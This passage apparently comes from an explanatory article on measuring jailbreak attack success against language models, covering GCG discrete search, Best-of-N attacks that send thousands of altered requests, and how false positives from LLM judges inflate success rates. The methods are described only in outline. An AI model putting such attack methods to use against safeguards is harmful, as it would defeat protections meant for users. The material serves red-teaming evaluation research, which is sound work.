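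Sampling several answers after a long discrete search adds little compute, so there is little reason to report only one. One GCG step takes about as much compute as generating 92 answers, which means that 50 answers at the end of a 250-step run add about 0.2%.

"Attack success rate" can refer to any of these figures or a combination of them. In their tests, Ehghaghi and colleagues count a trial as a success if any of up to ten steps succeeds, and they report the average over ten random seeds. Their figure therefore combines a maximum over the steps within each restart with an average over restarts.

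### When the judge is wrong

One forward pass is enough to check whether an attack on an image classifier has worked. Checking an attack on a language model usually means having another language model, the judge, decide whether the answer is harmful. The judge's false positives matter more when an attack counts as successful if any attempt succeeds. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 39% of the time.

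*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper gives these counts but swaps the percentages.) On a balanced selection of the same answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample left out every answer that the first judge had considered safe, including the obvious refusals, so judges aren't necessarily this inaccurate in general.

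Correcting for false positives changed the ranking of attacks in one comparison. Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts any flagged answer as a success, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards.

Beyer and colleagues found a smaller effect. In their check of 400 flagged answers, people agreed with the judge on 59% of those from single attempts. Where the judge had flagged only one answer out of many, they agreed on 54%. After correction, discrete search on Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 65% to 62% with 50 answers, compared with a drop from 32% to 25% with one. (The second drop looks too small, since 59% of 32% is 19%.)

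The two results are compatible because the correction depends on how many answers the judge flags for each request. If each flag is right 54% of the time, a request with one flagged answer has a 54% chance of being a real success, while a request with five has a 98% chance. Best-of-N can produce a single flagged answer after thousands of attempts, so the correction lowers its success rate the most.

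The 98% figure depends on the judge's errors being independent, which is doubtful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy varied a lot between types of request, and on some types they almost all agreed and were consistently wrong. Five flagged answers to the same request may therefore all result from the same mistake, and Beyer and colleagues' corrected figures could still be too high.

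*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This uses more compute than stopping at the first, but early stopping is safe on images only because no judge is needed there to determine whether an attack succeeded.
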